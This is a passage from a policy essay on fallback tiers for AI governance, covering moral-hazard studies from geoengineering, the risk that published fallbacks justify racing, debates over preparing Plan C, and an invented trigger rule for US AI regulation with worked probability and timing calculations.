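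Experiments on the public are less worrying. Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) did find that Americans who read about carbon removal tended to see climate change as less of a threat, which went with less support for cutting emissions. But Malcolm Fairbrother (2016) found that a short introduction to solar geoengineering had no effect on most British people's willingness to pay taxes on polluting energy. Christine Merk and colleagues (2016) gave more than 650 Germans the chance to spend real money on offsetting emissions, and those who had learned about solar geoengineering spent more, perhaps because the idea of spraying particles into the sky frightened them.

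The studies differ in country, technology and what they measured, so they don't strictly contradict each other. None of them tested oil companies or finance ministers, who have more to gain from delay than ordinary survey respondents.

Fear of this effect can also do harm. Talbot Andrews, Andrew Delton and Reuben Kline (2022) had groups play a game in which "citizens" paid to prevent a climate disaster and a "policymaker" decided whether to also use geoengineering. Citizens kept paying when the policymaker used it. But policymakers expected them to stop, so they avoided geoengineering, even though using it would have made everyone better off. An AI strategist who hides a useful fallback for fear of how people will react could be making the same mistake.

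### Permission to race

A company could cite a published fallback as expert approval for racing with a modest safety budget. In *AI 2040*, the companies do something similar when they offer to spend 20% of their compute on safety. Since Plan D asks for only 1%, a company that spent 5% could say it was doing five times what the experts required.

The team tries to prevent this by calling its lower-ranked plans bad. Hamamoto quotes the team describing Plan C as "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan" and Plan D as "atrocious". In the Plan D story, companies call their race "responsible scaling". Even the announcement of Plan A, the team's favourite, has the subtitle "The least bad plan we currently know of".

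On the scenario's website, the AI Futures Project agrees that it is generally right to choose the lesser evil but refuses to advocate a strategy with such a high chance of extinction or dictatorship. It suspects that the heads of the leading companies are racing because each considers himself the lesser evil. The team therefore describes the lower tiers without recommending them. Anybody who reads the document should understand this, but a lobbyist can quote a lower-tier plan without mentioning that the team doesn't recommend it.

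Research on racing more safely is open to the same misuse. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute between customers, safety research and making AI more capable. In the model, if racing at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts that chance to 51% without delaying any new capability. Taking compute from capability research as well changes the risk by at most one percentage point.

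Lifland also puts the risk under a race at 75%, though he counts only misaligned takeovers. A company could misuse Gan's result to argue against regulation by combining it with Lifland's estimates and claiming that a race with a safety budget gives a 49% chance of survival, slightly better than Lifland's 45% for domestic regulation. But Gan's model assumes the 75%, and the improvement depends on how quickly it assumes safety research reduces the risk. The model also already includes a regulator, who limits how much customers lose and how long capabilities can be delayed.

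### The case for preparing anyway

Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, argues that the AI safety movement now neglects its fallbacks. He uses "Plan A" for any global pause and "Plan C" for nearly everything people might do if the race continues. In his Plan C, the companies that take alignment seriously stop together just before superintelligence and spend their joint lead, perhaps two or six months, on safety research. He calls this dangerous but can't think of much better if nobody secures a pause in time.

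Until about 2023, he says, most people in the field thought a global pause was unlikely and prepared for Plan C. ChatGPT then made the public take AI seriously, and the field rightly put more work into a pause. He thinks it has since gone too far. Some newcomers have never heard of Plan C or think it is a plot to distract them from Plan A, and older members scorn it.

Alexander opposes a view he calls SURA, "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", which holds that careful companies must stop even if rivals carry on, and that their employees should resign. He objects that SURA has no plan for what happens if the race continues without them. Mowshowitz similarly expects governments in a crisis to use whatever bad tools are at hand if nobody has prepared good ones.

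Alexander's opponents are right that his fallback interferes with the first choice. It works best if the careful companies are as far ahead as possible, which gives them a reason to race now and promise to stop later. Climate modellers similarly allowed more emissions now in return for carbon removal later. In *AI 2040*, the leading company does pause, but grudgingly and not for long. Other fallbacks, such as training regulators or protecting whistleblowers, don't require anyone to race.

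Lifland's estimates give a sense of how much harm a published fallback would have to do before it was better left unpublished. Suppose that some course other than the deal has an 80% chance of happening and can be improved by preparation, and that publishing the fallback raises survival in those cases by 2 percentage points. That adds 1.6 points to overall survival. Each point of probability that moves from the deal to the race costs 0.47 points, so publishing does more good than harm unless it makes the deal at least 3.4 points less likely:

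1.6 ÷ 0.47 ≈ 3.4

Even if publishing the fallback ruined the deal completely, it could not do that much damage by the estimate of the author who gave the deal only a 3% chance, but it could by Kokotajlo's, which started at 15%. The fallback might also weaken domestic regulation, by letting companies argue that a safety budget is enough. Each point that moves from regulation to the race takes 0.20 points off the benefit, so a shift of 8 points would cancel it. The 2-point improvement is an invented figure, and the case for publishing depends on somebody using the fallback to prepare, since one that exists only on paper might add nothing.

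### Deciding that the ideal plan has failed

A tiered plan also needs a rule for when to move down a tier. Without one, people will tend to decide according to their interests. A company that wants to race can say that diplomacy has failed after one bad summit, while campaigners who have spent years on a treaty may never admit that it is out of reach. A breakdown in talks is not a reliable sign of failure either. The Soviets walked out of the missile talks in 1983 and signed a treaty four years later.

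Some fallbacks don't require giving up on the ideal plan. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, which makes the fallback a step towards the deal. But a president who sabotages Chinese data centres will find it very hard to propose mutual inspections the next year, so a strict rule matters most for sabotage.

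The ideal plan could also become unworkable if dangerous AI no longer needed huge numbers of chips. One commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement suggested making this the plan's main tripwire. Governments could track this by measuring how much compute it takes to match the previous year's best model.

### Buterin's triggers

Buterin proposed agreeing on triggers in advance to settle who was right about AI. His examples were 25% unemployment, "super-pandemics" and something involving killer drones. If enough of them occurred in time, the case for a slowdown would gain legitimacy, and if not, the sceptics' case would.

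Suppose a worried campaigner thinks the triggers have a 70% chance of occurring and a sceptic thinks 10%. A slowdown is worth 10 to the campaigner and costs the sceptic 10. If the triggers don't occur, the campaigner drops the demand, which costs the campaigner 5 and is worth 5 to the sceptic. Each expects to gain:

campaigner: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5

sceptic: 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5

But once the triggers have occurred, the sceptic loses 10 by keeping the promise and nothing by breaking it. This is why Mowshowitz doubts that anyone would honour such a deal. Anthropic's original promise to hold back dangerous models had the same weakness, because the company could rewrite it. Buterin suggested that social media could help people find and make these deals without relying on governments or chief executives, but admitted this was probably naive.

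His unemployment trigger might also come too late. Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs first and everyone else's later. If so, AI could take over AI research while most people still have work. American unemployment last reached about 25% in 1933, and even in April 2020 it stayed below 15%.

A trigger is harder to ignore when it takes effect by default and someone must act to stop it. The UN resolution behind the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let any party to the deal report a serious breach. Sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that decision. Britain, France and Germany used this rule in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later despite objections from Russia and China.

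However, automatic rules don't guarantee that the first choice will succeed. In 2011 the US Congress gave a committee until late November to agree on a plan to reduce the deficit. If it failed, automatic spending cuts that both parties disliked would follow. The committee still didn't agree on a plan. The cuts began in March 2013, two months late, and Congress later softened them several times.

### A trigger for *AI 2040*

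Congress could write a similar rule for AI. Here is an invented example that uses some of the AI Futures Project's numbers:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Outside auditors find that AI has made research at any leading American company three times as fast |
| Date | 1 July 2029, if no company has reached the threshold by then |
| Condition | American and Chinese inspectors have not begun counting each other's chips under a signed deal |
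| Named actor | The US Secretary of Commerce, who must act within 30 days |
| Action | Large AI companies must spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on published safety research |
| End | A deal with China takes effect, or Congress votes to lift the rule |

In the team's race scenario, research goes five times as fast once AI does all the coding, and superintelligence follows about a year later. The rule should therefore take effect before research reaches that speed. Suppose AI makes research 1.5 times as fast at the start of 2028, and the multiplier doubles every nine months. It reaches the threshold of three in October 2028 and five about six and a half months later. If auditors report every three months and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, the rule takes effect at most four months after the threshold is reached, more than two months before the multiplier reaches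 five.

If the figure doubles every four months instead, it goes from three to five in about three months, and the rule could come too late. To prevent that, Congress would need to require monthly audits or set a lower threshold. If the figure doubles only every two years, it doesn't reach three until 2030, so the July 2029 date takes effect first. Auditors would also have to measure the figure themselves, because a company could avoid the rule by reporting a low one.

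Bargaining theory helps to explain a flaw in this trigger. If talks fail, it slows American companies, which improves China's alternative to a deal and gives Beijing a reason to stall. Chinese companies would slow down too, but only while they depended on copying American ones. American companies might also prefer the rule, because the deal would stop them from training new models for a year.

Congress could deal with the first problem by adding a measure China would dislike, such as much stricter enforcement of chip export controls from the same date. NATO's dual-track decision worked this way, since Moscow did not want the missiles that NATO promised to deploy if talks failed. Congress could deal with the second problem by tightening the limits on American companies every six months until there was a deal, though companies would lobby against that and Congress could always vote to lift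 the rule.
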